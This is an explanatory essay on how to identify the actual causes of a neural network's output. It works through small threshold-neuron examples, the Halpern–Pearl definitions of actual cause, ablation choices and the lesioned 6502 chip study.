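# Which synapses or input features caused a neural network's output?

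## What does it mean to ask what caused one output?

An actual cause is something that happened and brought about a particular event. Courts and accident investigators look for actual causes, and we can also look for the actual causes of an event inside a neural network, whether the network is brain tissue or a computer program. In *What Caused What?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2019) ask which combination of synapses made a neuron fire, and which features of a picture made an image classifier mislabel it. They argue that such questions have no straightforward answer, even for someone who knows every element of the network, how the elements connect and what state each was in.

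### Neurons, synapses and weights

A neuron is a cell that receives signals and passes them on. Caltech's *How Do Neurons Work and Change Over Time?* explains that the signals arrive as chemicals at the cell's branches, called dendrites. The chemicals open channels for charged particles, which changes the electric charge inside the cell. If the change reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a pulse down its axon, a long extension of the cell. At the end of the axon, the signal crosses a small junction, called a synapse, to the next neuron.

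Artificial networks borrow this scheme loosely. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025) describes nodes that hold values in place of neurons, and connections of adjustable strength in place of synapses, and adds that the differences from the brain are significant. The strength of a connection is a number, its weight, which scales the signal passing through. The value that a node takes on a given input is its activation. In the ordinary layered network that Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, sets out, each node multiplies every incoming activation by its weight, adds up the results, adds a constant of its own (the bias) and puts the total through a fixed function:

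activation = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A node with inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and a bias of 0.5 has a total of 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. A common choice of f leaves positive totals alone and sets negative ones to zero, so the activation is 2. If the second weight were −6, the total would be −0.5 and the activation zero. The bias acts as a threshold because it sets how strong the incoming signals must be before the node responds. Training adjusts the weights and biases, which normally stay fixed afterward.

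All of these numbers can be inspected, but AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go, shows how little that can help. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its "value networks", which evaluate board positions, and its "policy networks", which select moves. These networks narrow a search through possible continuations, so every move AlphaGo played depended on both the networks and the search. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) recounts that AlphaGo's own team put the chance of a human playing its famous thirty-seventh move in the second game against Lee Sedol at one in 10,000. The team could record every parameter and every step of the computation, but Albantakis and colleagues still consider it hard to determine which part of the pattern on the board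 caused the program to choose a particular move.

Press and Golubev write that the decisions of modern chess engines are often difficult to understand. Their method has a language model look for properties of the board, such as a bishop trapped behind its own pawns, that appear after the engine's preferred move but not after a weaker one. These properties may well explain why the move is good, but they do not necessarily show what caused the engine to pick it. Press and Golubev do not claim to have found that cause. They score an explanation by how well its ideas carry over to new positions, not by how closely it matches the engine's internal reasoning.

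### The network as a causal model

A record contains only what happened, but identifying a cause also requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. The usual tool for this is a causal model, which is a set of variables and equations that give the values of some variables in terms of others. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, divides the variables into exogenous ones, which factors outside the model determine, and endogenous ones, which the equations determine. In one of his examples, X = U + Y, so if U is 2 and Y is 3, then X is 5 regardless of the values of any other variables. This equation makes X depend on Y, but it does not imply that forcing X to a new value would change Y. If there is no feedback, the exogenous values determine all the others, and one can solve the equations in order.

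A trained network already has this form. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes out a small one in three lines:

H₁ = f₁(X)
H₂ = f₂(H₁)
Y = f₃(H₂)

The input X is exogenous. The two layers of hidden activations, H₁ and H₂, and the output Y are endogenous, each defined by its layer's arithmetic. The computation has no randomness, so the same input always gives the same output. Bleher gives each neuron its own variable. Networks with loops also fit if each neuron is treated as a new variable at every time step, as Albantakis and colleagues do.

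In most of science, a causal model is a hypothesis, and a missing variable can invalidate it. By contrast, Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, calls artificial neural networks complete causal graphs because they fully account for how any valid input becomes an output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, note that researchers can measure and change even the smallest variables in a deep learning model with perfect precision, unlike those in weather, brains or economies. For a living neuron, researchers first have to find the equations by experiment, and may get them wrong.

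An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of letting its equation determine it. Halpern defines this as replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving all the other equations unchanged. Setting a hidden neuron to zero is an intervention, and so is setting it to the activation it had on another input.

Observing a network's activity is no substitute for intervening on it. Suppose an image classifier labels a photograph of a striped deckchair "zebra". Two of its hidden neurons respond to stripes, but only one has a path to the output. Both are active whenever the label is "zebra", so recordings of their activity don't distinguish them. Switching off the neuron with no path to the output leaves the label unchanged.

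A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Bleher lists three steps for evaluating one, which are inferring the exogenous values that produced the observed outcome, changing the chosen variable, and running the equations forward. The first step is partly guesswork for a patient or an economy, but an artificial network's input is usually recorded, and the other two steps require only computation.

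The second step requires deciding whether the picture would also have been different if a hidden neuron had been silent. On the standard reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) traces to the philosopher David Lewis, everything before the neuron, including the picture, stays as it was and only the neuron changes, as in Halpern's replacement. Bleher instead shifts the input until the neuron falls silent, because forcing it to zero can put the network into a state that no input would produce. The two procedures can give different answers about what would have happened had the neuron been off.

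### One event and the general rule

Philosophers distinguish actual causation, which concerns particular events, from type causation, which concerns general rules. Halpern's example of a general rule is "smoking causes lung cancer", and his example of actual causation is the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused him to get cancer last year. The rule can be true even if a particular smoker's cancer had another cause. General causal claims are also ambiguous. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, noted that a sentence saying that events of one kind cause events of another could mean that some of them do, that all of them do, or that every event of the second kind has a cause of the first kind. He limited his analysis to particular cases.

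A neuron small enough to work through by hand makes the difference plain. Albantakis and colleagues use one with four inputs, A, B, C and D, each either on (1) or off (0). The neuron, M, fires when at least three of them are on:

M = 1 if A + B + C + D ≥ 3, and otherwise M = 0

All four weights are 1, and the threshold is 3. In the input 1110, A, B and C are on and D is off, so the weighted sum is 3 and M fires.

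Turning D on generally helps M fire. When D is on, M fires for four of the eight possible settings of A, B and C. When D is off, M fires only if A, B and C are all on. An experimenter who switched D on and off many times, while the other inputs varied at random, would rightly report that D promotes firing. But D was off when M fired on the input 1110, so this general rule, though true, doesn't help explain that firing.

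Similarly, even if ten thousand pictures show that stripes push the classifier towards "zebra", the stripes may not have contributed to its mistake on the deckchair.

### The but-for test

In 1748 David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. He then offered what he took to be a rewording: "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed." Lewis pointed out that the two definitions differ. The first is about regularities, and the second is about what would have happened in one case without the cause. Hume never followed up the second, and later empiricists mostly avoided it too, because nobody had a clear account of statements about things that did not happen.

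Lewis judged what would have happened without an event by looking at what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which the event is absent. He admitted that similarity between worlds is vague, and that this makes causation vague too. A causal model avoids this vagueness because its equations determine the result of every change. The counterfactuals that Albantakis and colleagues consider are the other states the system could be in.

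The resulting rule is the but-for test, which Halpern describes as standard in the law: C caused E if E would not have happened without C. In a causal model, X = x is a but-for cause of an outcome if both of them actually happened and there is some other value x′ such that setting X to x′ would have removed the outcome. The words "some other value" matter more than they seem to. An on-off input has only one alternative. A pixel with 256 levels of brightness has 255, and the outcome may survive most of them. (Lewis himself took the test to define causal dependence and counted as a cause anything linked to the effect by a chain of such dependences, a refinement meant for cases where a backup cause stands ready.)

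For the four-input neuron on input 1110, applying the test means changing one input at a time:

| Change | New input | Inputs on | Does M fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1110 | 3 | Yes |
| A off | 0110 | 2 | No |
| B off | 1010 | 2 | No |
| C off | 1100 | 2 | No |
| D on | 1111 | 4 | Yes |

M would not have fired if A, B or C had been off, so each was a but-for cause of the firing, and D was not. That is surely the right answer here, but the test fails when all four inputs are on, because M would still fire if just one of them were off. The test also yields three causes, and people often pick out one as "the" cause, perhaps the most unusual one or the one they could have controlled. Lewis offered no account of how people make this choice, and nothing in the equations favours A over B.

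The table varies the signals arriving at the synapses but not the weights, because this model treats the weights as fixed parts of the equation. To ask whether a weight caused the output, we have to make it a variable. Setting A's weight to zero stops M from firing on 1110, just as switching A off does. Changing D's weight makes no difference on that input, because D's signal is zero.

### Necessary, sufficient, or how much?

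The but-for test checks only whether something was necessary in the circumstances. A was necessary for M to fire on this occasion because D was off, but M fires without A on the input 0111.

Someone who asks for a cause may instead want to know which inputs were sufficient, meaning that holding them at their actual values guarantees the output whatever values the others take. A and B are not sufficient together, because M does not fire on 1100. Adding C makes the group sufficient, because M then fires whether D is on or off. The smallest group of this kind is called a sufficient set, and on 1110 there is only one. The idea goes back to Hume's first definition of cause. Lewis reports that the regularity theories of his day defined a cause, roughly, as a member of a minimal set of actual conditions that are jointly sufficient for the effect, given the laws of nature.

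So on 1110, necessity and sufficiency lead to the same three inputs, but each input was necessary by itself, while only the three together were sufficient. Even in this case, researchers disagree about whether to report three causes or one joint cause. Albantakis and colleagues report one joint cause in their formal account.

Others want to know how much each input contributed. Suppose the neuron instead has three inputs, with weights of 5, 1 and 1, and a threshold of 7. When all three are on, the total is exactly 7, so removing any one of them stops the neuron from firing. The three inputs are therefore equal by the but-for test, and equal in their contribution to the firing. But removing the first cuts the total from 7 to 2, while removing either of the others cuts it only to 6, so the first contributes five times as much to the total as each of the others. A figure for contribution means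 little unless we say which output it refers to.

Researchers who study the internals of language models mostly work with quantities of this kind. Mueller describes the usual one, the indirect effect. For example, researchers give the model "The manager", which should be followed by "is" rather than "are". They then replace the activation of one internal part with the value it takes on "The managers", and measure how much this changes the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs.

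The three questions about the deckchair misclassified as a zebra need different experiments. We can test whether the stripes were necessary by painting them out and checking whether the answer changes. We can test whether they were sufficient by keeping them and varying everything else in the picture. We can measure how much they contributed by how far the score for "zebra" falls when they are removed. If it falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and "zebra" still has the highest score, the stripes contributed a good deal to the score, but the classifier would have made the mistake without them.

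## Why is a complete description of the network not an answer?

A complete description of what a network did on one input consists of a record and a mechanism. The record is the value of every input and activation, and the mechanism is the weights, biases and equations that turned each layer's values into the next. The record alone is not enough to identify the cause of the output, because mechanisms in which the inputs play quite different roles can produce the same record. Even someone who has both must still decide which question to answer with them.

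### One record, three mechanisms

Consider three neurons, each with two inputs, A and B. The OR neuron fires if at least one input is on. The AND neuron fires only if both are on. The agreement neuron fires if the inputs match, so it fires when both are on and also when both are off. (A single neuron that compares a weighted sum with a threshold cannot do this last job, so an agreement neuron would really be a small network with a hidden layer.)

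All three fire on the input 11. As Albantakis and colleagues point out, the same things happen in each case, and the differences appear only when we look at the mechanism:

| Neuron | 11 (actual input) | 01 (A off) | 10 (B off) | 00 (both off) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Fires | Fires | Fires | Silent |
| AND | Fires | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Agreement | Fires | Silent | Silent | Fires |

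Either input alone would have made the OR neuron fire, so neither was necessary. Both were necessary for the AND neuron. Switching off just one input stops both the AND neuron and the agreement neuron from firing, but switching off both inputs stops only the AND neuron. Turning A on makes the AND neuron fire when B is on and has no effect when B is off. It makes the agreement neuron fire when B is on but stops it when B is off, so averaged over the two settings of B, A makes no difference to the agreement neuron. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that only the pair of inputs had an effect on the agreement neuron, and that neither input had an effect of its own. They also name the pair as the cause of the AND neuron's firing, but they conclude that each input had its own effect on that neuron as well.

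The mechanism without a record of what happened doesn't identify the cause either. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) uses the example of a forest that burns if lightning strikes or an arsonist drops a lit match. The equation for the fire holds even on days when nothing burns, so to identify what started a particular fire, we also need to know whether there was lightning, a match or both.

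### When no single input was necessary

If there was both a match and lightning, the forest fire was overdetermined, meaning that several causes were present and fewer would have been enough. Either one would have burned the forest without the other, so by the but-for test, neither caused the fire.

The four-input neuron M has the same problem on the input 1111, because it still fires when we switch off any single input. But M would have been silent with all four off, and nothing else acts on it, so the four inputs together made it fire.

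Nobody could complain of missing information here. M has only sixteen possible inputs, and we know what it does on every one of them. That is enough to answer all of these questions about the input 1111:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Which single inputs were necessary? | None |
| What is the smallest group that would silence M if switched off? | Any two inputs (six pairs) |
| What is the smallest group that guarantees firing if kept on? | Any three inputs (four triples) |
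| What is the smallest such group if we take it for granted that D is on? | Any two of A, B and C (three pairs) |
| If we treat AB and CD as two halves, which halves were necessary? | Both |

A change set is a smallest group of inputs whose change would alter the output. On this input, M has six change sets, each a pair, and four sufficient sets, each a triple. Two people may agree completely about how M behaves even if one says that a pair caused the firing and the other says that a triple did. Published definitions of actual cause differ in a similar way. Each of the four inputs is a cause under the original Halpern–Pearl definition, and each pair is a cause under Halpern's later modification. Albantakis and colleagues settle on one triple but leave open which one.

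### What the description leaves open

A complete description of a network does not settle which alternative to compare with, what to hold fixed, whether to look for necessary or sufficient conditions, how large the parts named as causes should be, or how to handle overdetermination.

Most quantities in a real network could have taken many other values. In a procedure called ablation, researchers remove or neutralise an internal part to see what changes, and they must put some value in its place. Geiger and colleagues list the common choices as zero, the part's average over a set of inputs, its actual value with random noise added, and the value it takes on a different input.

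Whether a neuron's activity counts as a cause can depend on what we replace it with. Suppose a hidden neuron has an activation of 5 on our picture and an average of 4 over all pictures. It is the only input to an output neuron, with a weight of 1, and the output neuron fires if it receives at least 3. If we replace the 5 with zero, the output neuron doesn't fire, so the hidden neuron's activity was a but-for cause. If we replace the 5 with the average, the output neuron still fires, so the activity was not a but-for cause. The weights, the picture and the recorded activations are the same in both cases.

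Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, note that critics find zero a somewhat arbitrary choice, which is one reason some researchers prefer the average. But setting the neuron to zero tests whether it mattered that the neuron was active at all, while setting it to its average tests whether it mattered that the neuron was more active than usual.

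What we hold fixed matters just as much. On 1111, A is not a but-for cause, but if we hold D off, switching off A does silence M. Some definitions allow this, within limits, to deal with overdetermination. We can also treat something as background and refuse to consider alternatives to it, as Halpern and Hitchcock do with oxygen in a forest fire. They cite the legal scholars Hart and Honoré, who observed that it makes sense to blame a fire on oxygen only where there was reason to think its presence was abnormal. Albantakis and colleagues imagine M as a vote in which D always votes no. The yes votes of the other three then count for more than they would if D could have voted either way.

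The last row of the table shows the effect of grouping inputs into larger parts. None of the four inputs was necessary on its own, but when they were grouped into two halves, each half was necessary, because switching off either one leaves only two inputs on. Similarly, changing any single pixel in a photograph may not alter the label, even though repainting the whole striped area would.

Halpern and Hitchcock give the example of a serious traffic accident. An engineer might blame the design of the road, an educator the driver's training, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. All four answers are reasonable, and each comes from a different choice of variables. Halpern and Hitchcock regard the results of interventions as objective, since anyone can in principle check them, but they consider the choice of variables partly subjective. They accept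 that this makes judgments of actual causation partly subjective too, and acknowledge that most philosophers who write about actual causation assume otherwise.

When both inputs to the OR neuron are 1, its output is overdetermined, because either input alone would be enough to make it fire. One could report two causes, no cause, a joint cause, or one cause without saying which. A court dividing the blame between two arsonists might want a report of two causes. An engineer deciding what to switch off needs to know that stopping the output requires switching off both inputs.

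### Too many groups to check

If groups count as parts, there are a great many parts. Each input is either in a group or out of it, so n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. M's inputs have 16 subsets, while a small greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and therefore about 10²³⁶ subsets. A computer testing a billion billion subsets every second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁶.

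A single test can also take a lot of work. A group of pixels is sufficient only if the network gives the same label for every possible setting of the other pixels, so running it once with those pixels changed doesn't establish sufficiency.

A search can skip most subsets. It could start with all 784 pixels fixed and release them one at a time, keeping a pixel fixed only if releasing it would allow the label to change. That takes 784 steps, but releasing a pixel requires proof that no setting of the released pixels would change the label. The search may also miss the smallest sufficient group. For example, a neuron might fire if A and B are both on, or if C is on. When all three are on, AB and C are each sufficient, and neither can be trimmed further. A search that releases C first would end up with AB, the larger group.

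There is probably no shortcut that always works, either. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews earlier proofs that finding the smallest change set of a neural network is NP-hard. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Finding the smallest sufficient set belongs to a class of problems that they think is even harder. A computer can quickly find the smallest change set for a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple tests, so the difficulty depends on the kind of model as well as the number of inputs.

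The same holds for a network's internal parts. Adolfi and colleagues studied questions about circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular behaviour. They asked, for example, which neurons would reproduce an output by themselves, and which would change it if removed. They found that many of these questions are NP-hard, even for shallow networks. Accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest does not make the problem easy.

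These are worst-case results, and a particular trained network could have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. They also found that a computer can quickly solve a less demanding problem: finding a set of neurons that reproduces the output, along with one neuron whose removal would stop the set from doing so. The other neurons in the set may or may not be needed.

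### A chip with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tested the methods of brain research on a device that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's video game console. Another team had already photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, are connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run the original games, and it could provide the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire.

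Jonas and Kording modeled one experiment on lesion studies, in which neuroscientists look at what an animal or a patient can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and then tried to start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They counted a game as lost if the chip never drew the first frame.

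| Games lost | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be off by one.)

There were thus 186 transistors that one game needed and the other two did not. If brain cells showed this pattern, someone might well claim to have found cells specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this kind of finding "grossly misleading", because no transistor on the chip is specific to a game. Transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, which any program can use. Presumably one game used some operation before its first frame that the others did not. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would carry over to other games.

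The but-for claims are still true. Donkey Kong did fail to start with any one of those transistors stuck on. The mistake is to infer that a transistor is for this game because the game needed it. It would also be a mistake to conclude that the 1,565 transistors in the top row did nothing. Some may have been active but dispensable, like each input to M on 1111, and others may matter only after the first frame. The transistors could also have been grouped differently if they had been forced off instead of on.

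Recording activity didn't help much either. Some transistors switched at rates that closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but Jonas and Kording examined five of them and knew from the chip's design that none was directly related to brightness.

They thought the lesions would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function, for instance by having the processor repeat the same arithmetic operation at every step. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) describes a narrower experiment on the same chip. The researchers disturbed single transistors and looked for effects on others within a short period. In one stretch of 128 half-clocks, the chip's basic time steps, they found only around 300 causal pairs among about 36,000 pairs of transistors. This result is clear, but it answers a much narrower question than how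 the chip runs Donkey Kong.

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski calls the comparison between the chip and brains "provocative, but misleading". He points out that brains respond variably, rewire themselves as they learn and have many circuits that can substitute for each other. These are good reasons not to judge neuroscience by one chip, but they don't make a full record more informative. Substitute circuits make lesions harder to interpret, because damage to one circuit may have no visible effect if another takes over. Researchers studying a living brain also lack many of the facts that Jonas and Kording had from the start.

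### Once the question is precise

One could object that the problem is an underspecified question, not the description. Every question in the table about M had exactly one answer, which followed from the description. If we state which alternatives to consider, what to hold fixed and what counts as a cause, a complete description of a deterministic network determines what caused its output.

That is correct, and nothing about neural networks makes causation in them mysterious. But the network's equations do not determine which question to ask, so somebody has to choose one. Halpern and Pearl say in *Causes and Explanations* that the choice depends partly on what the model is for. An engineer who wants to stop a classifier from calling deckchairs zebras needs a change set, because it identifies what to alter. Someone who suspects that the classifier responds only to the stripes would do better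 to look for a sufficient set.

Whoever chooses a model must be able to defend it, and Halpern and Hitchcock compare this to the position of a lawyer who argues that faulty brakes caused an accident. One check they propose is to keep adding variables to the model. If the verdict stops changing, that is a strong reason to accept it, but if it keeps changing, the other side has grounds to object.

A computer may be unable to answer a precise question in a reasonable time, and if it can, the answer may be too long for anyone to take in. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that a description has to be compact to give people what they would call a meaningful understanding. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody knows of a comparably short way to judge a position in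 Go. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but after training, what it has learned is stored in millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording could inspect every weight and still be unable to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

Researchers have since learned a good deal about the insides of networks. Even so, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a field whose researchers can measure and manipulate everything inside a model and have many intriguing results, but have reached little consensus on an overall framework.

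Lillicrap and Kording were writing about understanding a whole network, which is harder than explaining one output. The cause of M's firing on 1110 is three inputs, and a single move in Go might have a short explanation even if the program's play as a whole has none. But a single output isn't guaranteed to have a short explanation. Bassan and colleagues report a common complaint that the strict definition of a sufficient set can produce very large, uninformative sets, because it also covers settings of the remaining pixels that don't resemble any real photograph.

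Many researchers therefore relax the definition and require only that the label stay the same with a certain probability, say 95%, when the remaining pixels vary at random. The resulting groups can be much smaller, but the answer also depends on the chosen probability and on how the pixels are randomized.

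## Which inputs count as causes on the Halpern–Pearl definition?

The best-known attempt to make the question precise is the definition of actual cause by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They published it in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern revised it again in 2015. All three versions relax the but-for test, so that something can count as a cause if it passes the test in altered circumstances, even if it fails in the actual ones. The versions differ in which alterations they allow. The 2015 version is the simplest and allows the fewest.

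### The three conditions

In the 2015 version, a group of variables with certain values is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The variables really had those values, and the outcome really occurred.
2. Some change to the variables in the group would have removed the outcome, perhaps while we hold certain other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the group meets the first two conditions.

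The group can be a single variable. The third condition excludes any variable the group doesn't need. Halpern notes that without this condition, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause. The second condition is the main test. If we hold no variables fixed, it is the but-for test applied to a group, so every but-for cause is still a cause.

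In symbols, K is the causal model, u the values of the exogenous variables, X the group, x its actual values and φ the outcome. The sign ⊨ means "makes true", ¬φ means that φ is false, and square brackets contain interventions:

AC1: (K, u) ⊨ X = x and (K, u) ⊨ φ

AC2: there are a set W of other variables, whose actual values are w, and an alternative setting x′ of X, such that (K, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

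AC3: no proper subset of X satisfies AC1 and AC2

Halpern calls the choice of W, w and x′ a witness, and he calls each member of a group that meets the definition "part of a cause". Only endogenous variables can be causes, so we give each network input a variable that copies the value arriving from outside.

### A cause that disables its own backup

The reason for holding variables at their actual values is preemption, in which one cause acts and so stops a backup cause from acting. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was perfect, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. Her throw is therefore not a cause by the but-for test, though almost everyone would call it one.

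The same thing can happen with four neurons. A excites E directly. A also blocks R, a relay that would otherwise have passed B's signal on to E:

R = 1 if B = 1 and A = 0, and otherwise R = 0
E = 1 if A = 1 or R = 1, and otherwise E = 0

A and B are both on, so R is silent and E fires.

| Intervention | R | Does E fire? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Silent | Yes |
| A off | Active | Yes |
| A off, R held silent | Silent | No |
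| B off | Silent | Yes |
| B off, R held silent | Silent | Yes |

Switching A off releases R, which then makes E fire, so the but-for test misses A. If we hold R at its actual value, switching A off silences E, so A is a cause. Switching B off doesn't silence E, whatever else we hold at its actual value, because A was on and was enough for E to fire. Switching off A and B together would also silence E, but the pair fails the third condition because A is a cause on its own, so B is not part of a cause either.

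Halpern defends holding R fixed by arguing that people reason this way about the bottle. To show that Suzy broke it, we point out that her rock hit it and Billy's did not. Similarly, R did not fire, so B's signal never reached E.

Which inputs count as causes here depends on whether the model includes R. E fires whenever A or B is on, like the OR neuron in the previous section. An investigator who could only set A and B and record E would have no relay to hold fixed, and would conclude that the pair was the cause. No number of such tests can distinguish preemption from overdetermination, because the two circuits give the same output for every input. The difference is visible only in the wiring and in the record of R.

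Hidden neurons can also turn a joint cause into two separate causes. Suppose a network computes OR with three hidden neurons. One fires if only A is on, one if only B is on, and one if both are, and the output fires if any of the three does. When both inputs are on, we can hold the first two neurons at their actual value of zero, and then switching off either input stops the output from firing. Each input is therefore a cause by itself, whereas for a plain OR neuron only the pair is. Halpern uses this structure in a version of the forest fire example and defends the result. Without the lightning, the forest would still have burned, but through a different mechanism, and someone who includes the mechanisms in the model presumably cares which one operated.

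### The neuron with four inputs

The neuron M fires when at least three of its four inputs are on. It has no hidden parts, and its inputs do not affect one another, so an input that we don't change keeps its actual value whether or not we hold it there. The causes are therefore the change sets.

When the inputs are 1110, A, B and C are each a cause. When they are 1111, each of the six pairs of inputs is a cause, so each input is part of a cause. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often part of a cause under his definition.

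An input can supply a large share of a neuron's total and still not be a cause on this definition. In one of Halpern's examples, one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and the fish die. This is like a neuron whose two inputs add 100 and 60 to its total. If the threshold is 120, each input is a cause. If it is 50, only the pair is. If it is 80, only the first input is a cause, because it was enough alone and the second was not, although the second supplied more than a third of the total. Halpern admits that the right answer in this last case is unclear, and that in law we would typically want to call the smaller polluter a contributing cause.

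### What the earlier versions allowed

The 2001 version lets us set other variables to values they did not actually have. On input 1111, we may switch D off, and then M depends on A, so each input is a cause by itself.

Without a further restriction, this freedom would make too many things count as causes. In the relay circuit, if we switched A off, E would depend on B, so B would count as a cause. The 2001 version therefore adds a test of sufficiency. When the suspected cause has its actual value, the outcome must still occur in the altered circumstances, even if we reset any of the remaining variables to their actual values. B fails this test because E does not fire when A is off, B is on and R is reset to silent.

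Pearl and another computer scientist, Mark Hopkins, soon found a counterexample, which also works as a neuron that fires if A and B are both on, or if C is on. Suppose the input is 101, so A and C are on and B is off. C clearly made the neuron fire, and A did nothing, because B was off. But if we switch B on and C off, the neuron depends on A, so the 2001 version counts A as a cause. The 2005 version requires the neuron to still fire with A on even if we make only some of these changes. If we switch C off and leave B alone, it doesn't fire, so A no longer counts as a cause. The 2015 version needs no sufficiency test, because it never gives the other variables new values.

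| Case | 2001 version | 2005 version | 2015 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| M on 1110 | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| M on 1111 | Each input | Each input | Each pair |
| Relay circuit, A and B on | A | A | A |
| "A and B, or C" on 101 | A, C | C | C |

Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause in the 2015 version is a cause in both earlier ones. The earlier versions also allow other causes, some of them odd. If a candidate wins by 17 votes to 2, the two dissenters are not causes of the victory. But if we add a third candidate who gets no votes, both earlier versions count the dissenters as causes, because we may now imagine eight of the winner's supporters switching to the third candidate, which would make a dissenter's vote decisive.

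Graded activations cause a similar problem. In the pollution example with a threshold of 80, the earlier versions of the definition count the second input as a cause if the first could have been 50, but not if the first could only be 0 or 100. Whether an input is a cause should hardly depend on values that some other neuron could have taken but didn't.

### Degrees of responsibility

The earlier permissiveness did have a use. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, build a measure of responsibility on the 2001 version. They count the fewest other variables, k, that we would have to change before the outcome depended on the suspected cause:

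degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Anything that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0. On 1110, M already depends on A, so k is 0 and A's responsibility is 1. On 1111, we first have to switch off one other input, so each input has a responsibility of 1/2. In an election won 11–0, five voters would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. In an election won 6–5, each of the winner's supporters has a responsibility of 1.

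This measure can be applied to a classifier without looking inside it. *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations* (Bertossi, 2026) gives an example in which a classifier with four on-off features labels the input 1001 as 0. Changing the first feature alone changes the label, so its responsibility is 1. Changing the second feature changes the label only if we also change the third and fourth, and changing just those two has no effect. If no smaller set of extra changes would work, the second feature's responsibility is 1/3.

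Responsibility depends on the number of changes, not their size. For the neuron with weights of 5, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 7, all three inputs have a responsibility of 1, even though the first adds five times as much to the total as either of the others. Responsibility therefore can't be used to measure how much each input contributes.

### One patch after another

The main complaint against the Halpern–Pearl approach is that its definition has gone through three versions, each a response to counterexamples. Halpern discusses one counterexample from the philosopher Clark Glymour and his colleagues, in which five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, they decide. If the last four agree and the first disagrees with them, the first decides. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote yes and the other three vote no, so the round-up goes ahead.

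In the 2015 version, only the first vote is a cause. If the second voter had said no, the last four votes would all have been no, and the first voter would still have got his way. In the earlier versions, all five votes are causes, including the three against. Halpern's intuition is that the first two votes were the causes. He gets that result by adding a variable for each of the three rules that records whether the rule applied and what outcome it gave. We can then hold the second rule inactive, so that a no from the second voter leaves the decision to the majority.

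In their review of Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*, Rosenberg and Glymour call the 2015 version of the definition clean and unambiguous but argue that it fails as a general tool. In their main example, a gang leader and an obedient henchman shoot someone at the same moment. Either shot would have killed the victim, and the henchman shoots if and only if the leader does. If the leader had not fired, neither would the henchman, so the leader's shot is a but-for cause. The henchman's shot is not a cause, or even part of one, a result Rosenberg and Glymour call "morally intolerable".

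Rosenberg and Glymour criticize Halpern's attempts to add a notion of normality to the definition even more strongly. These attempts go back at least to *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008), which adds assumptions about default behaviour to repair what Halpern called a "serious defect" in the definition. Rosenberg and Glymour find that each of the several versions in Halpern's book answers a counterexample to the previous one, but that all of them fail on the Suzy and Billy case, which the plain definition gets right.

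The relay circuit shows how that can happen. To find that A was a cause, we had to imagine R silent while A was off and B was on, a combination that R's equation rules out. If we reject such a witness as abnormal, A is no longer a cause by itself, and the pair is the cause instead. Bleher raised this problem about forcing a hidden neuron into a state that no input would produce. If we allow only realistic states, we lose the usual way of detecting preemption.

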